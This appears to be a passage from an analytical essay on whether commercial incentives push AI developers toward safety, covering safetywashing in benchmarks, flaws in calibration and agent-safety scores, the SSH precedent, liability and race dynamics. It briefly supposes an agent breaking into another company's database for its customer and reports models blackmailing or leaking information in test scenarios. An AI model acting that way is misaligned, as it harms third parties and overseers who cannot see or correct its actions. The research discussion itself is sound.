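Sometimes the same fault harms customers and outsiders, so a repair made for commercial reasons protects both groups. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* studies software makers' incentives when the same errors cause crashes and security failures and users can't easily tell which has happened. Users who blame the maker for both kinds of failure give it a reason to remove the errors. Something similar may be true of an AI agent that exceeds its authority, since it can damage its owner's files as well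 as other people's.

But an agent can be loyal to its customer and dangerous to everyone else. If it breaks into another company's database to find an answer its customer wanted, the customer may be pleased with the answer and never learn how the agent got it. A customer who wants to commit fraud would prefer an agent that obeys without question. The hopeful argument is right that customers will demand trustworthy agents, but they will mainly demand agents they themselves can trust.

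### Safety tests that measure ability

Claims that safety improves along with the product depend on safety tests, some of which mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined a wide range of tests for this problem. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later built CheatBench.

They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score for each of 26 chat models. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

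For comparison, the average correlation between one ability test and another was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Helping people supervise systems that know more than they do | GPQA | 78% |
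| Avoiding bias | Three tests | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −43% to −28% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked models' general ability. A developer can improve its scores on these tests by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They blame companies' public relations, researchers' efforts to win safety grants, and a habit of treating anything that comes from a safety team as safety research.

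The choice of formula can be enough to create the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, combines two quantities:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. Only the first part measures calibration, and lower scores are better. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that answers 90% correctly but always claims to be certain is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration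 alone had a 20.1% correlation.

These results suggest that some useful properties will improve as models get better, without any special fix. For example, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF's gains on TruthfulQA grew with model size. But if a method's safety benefit is really a gain in ability, a company that adopts it hasn't adopted a safety fix, and the adoption doesn't support the hopeful argument. In the Bayesian example, the two chances would then be equal and H1 would stay at 50%. The faults that worsen with ability, such as flattery and dangerous knowledge, will need fixes of their own.

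A high correlation doesn't prove that ability caused the better safety score. The companies that train the largest models also tend to spend the most on safety training, so some of the correlation may come from that spending. Ren and colleagues also tested models now more than two years old.

Later work supports their warning but finds a less uniform pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. A model's knowledge was strongly linked to its overall accuracy on this test but only weakly to how well it recognised harmless records.

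R-Judge's main score also rewards a useless strategy. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. All five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The tests also ranked the same models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, was the safest of 18 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. When Wang and colleagues had seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks, but the pattern disappeared when they had 18.

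Their most relevant result for the hopeful argument comes from simulated customer-service tasks. More knowledgeable models completed these tasks more often, but after adjusting for knowledge, they found that none of the three safety scores they could compare was clearly related to success. This doesn't support the idea that customers who choose the most effective agent will also get the safest one. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only a strong relationship, so a moderate one may exist. The more knowledgeable models were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios.

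*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes a similar trend in several tests, which found more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own, although the reviewers did not check those results themselves. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvements in ability would predict. Developers can therefore make progress on such faults, but only if they choose to work on them.

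Most tests also ignore how much harm a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. On such a test, a fix that prevents a hundred rude answers scores higher than one that prevents a single disaster. Such tests favour improvements users notice and undervalue filters against rare but catastrophic misuse.

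### Ways to make a fix pay

If developers mostly adopt profitable fixes, researchers and governments can speed up adoption of a fix by making it more profitable. Computer security is a useful precedent because buyers can't easily tell how secure a computer is, and an insecure computer can endanger other people's computers.

In the early 1990s, people often logged in to distant computers with telnet, which sent their passwords unencrypted. After someone stole passwords from his university's network, Tatu Ylönen wrote a secure replacement called SSH and released it in July 1995. It had about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000. *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003) credits its spread partly to convenience. SSH did everything telnet did and also let users see a distant program's windows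 on their own screens without adjusting the settings each time.

Secure ways of transferring files spread much more slowly, even though the usual method, FTP, also exposed passwords. The secure versions slowed transfers and offered no new convenience. This looks like the difference between a fix that improves the product and one that only burdens users, but other things differed too. Secure file transfer came in several incompatible versions, and a stolen file-transfer password often harmed only one user, whereas a stolen login could endanger a whole system. Rosasco and Larochelle advise developers to write a safe product that can directly replace the unsafe one and also offers something users want.

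A fix can also spread more easily if each adopter benefits without waiting for others. Anderson and Moore point out that a firm could benefit from SSH from the first day by using it internally. Some proposed repairs to the internet's basic systems help only once many organisations have installed them, so each has a reason to wait. Developers have a similar reason to delay adding a text watermark, because users who dislike it can move to a developer that hasn't added one.

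When a fix doesn't make a product more convenient, better information may still let sellers charge for it. Anderson and Moore explain the problem using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $2,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which. Buyers will offer no more than the average of $1,500. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls towards $1,000. Software makers have the same trouble charging for security that buyers can't check. Independent tests could help AI developers charge for safety, but only if a developer can't improve its score by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how strongly each new safety test correlates with general ability.

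Information alone won't make buyers pay to protect strangers, but liability can make companies more careful. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally refuse by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet, according to Anderson and Moore, the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that complaints would fail became careless. A developer that had to pay for the damage its agents do would, like the American banks, have a reason to take care.

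*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies several limits to this approach. Courts may find it hard to trace diffuse harm, such as lost trust in online information, to one company. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage would bear at most 1% of it. Liability and customers' reactions come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible or if a company gains a decisive lead before anyone can respond. Safety regulation can take effect earlier, but officials need to understand the technology, and developers may move to a country with weaker rules.

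Governments can also pay for safety directly. AE Studio suggests computing credits, grants and preferential contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods or openly test new ones. American purchasing rules probably helped to spread the dual master cylinder in this way. AE Studio also proposes that computing centres on federal land reserve some capacity for alignment research, but only if it is friendly to capabilities. That condition would direct support to fixes that companies already have a reason to develop and leave out those that most need help.

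A regulator that controls something valuable can offer permission instead of money, as the FAA did when it let airlines with reliable twin-engine jets fly shorter ocean routes. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that regulation can make unsafe methods more expensive and that public awareness can make safe ones more profitable. It predicted that a US executive order would make developers test their models for dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that incentives that depend on one government's policy may not last long enough for companies to plan around them.

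Competition can undo all of these incentives if a company that spends more on safety falls behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe a race in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster and its rivals follow, until even the winner gains little. They suggest that this doesn't happen with medicines, where speed is also valuable, because regulation, liability and market pressure have together set a minimum level of safety for every company.

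Without such a floor, companies have to decide whether to trust one another. If t is the chance that the rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

t × (gain if both cooperate) + (1 − t) × (gain if it cooperates alone) > t × (gain if it alone breaks the agreement) + (1 − t) × (gain if neither cooperates)

In the earlier example of a two-week pause, two firms would each gain $100 million if both paused and nothing if both continued, yet each did better by continuing, whatever its rival did. Suppose that large customers would leave a firm that broke the agreement, cutting its gain from continuing alone from $300 million to $50 million and the loss to the firm that paused from $200 million to $100 million. Pausing would then be worthwhile for a firm that was more than 67% sure its rival would also pause. If a government also paid $80 million to a firm that paused alone, the firm would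 need to be only about 29% sure.

Both changes make trust easier by reducing what a firm can lose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield add that companies can also raise t by being open about what they are doing, and that repeated dealings help because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation. They compare two American self-regulation schemes. The nuclear power industry's scheme has generally worked better than the chemical industry's, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish companies for breaking the rules.
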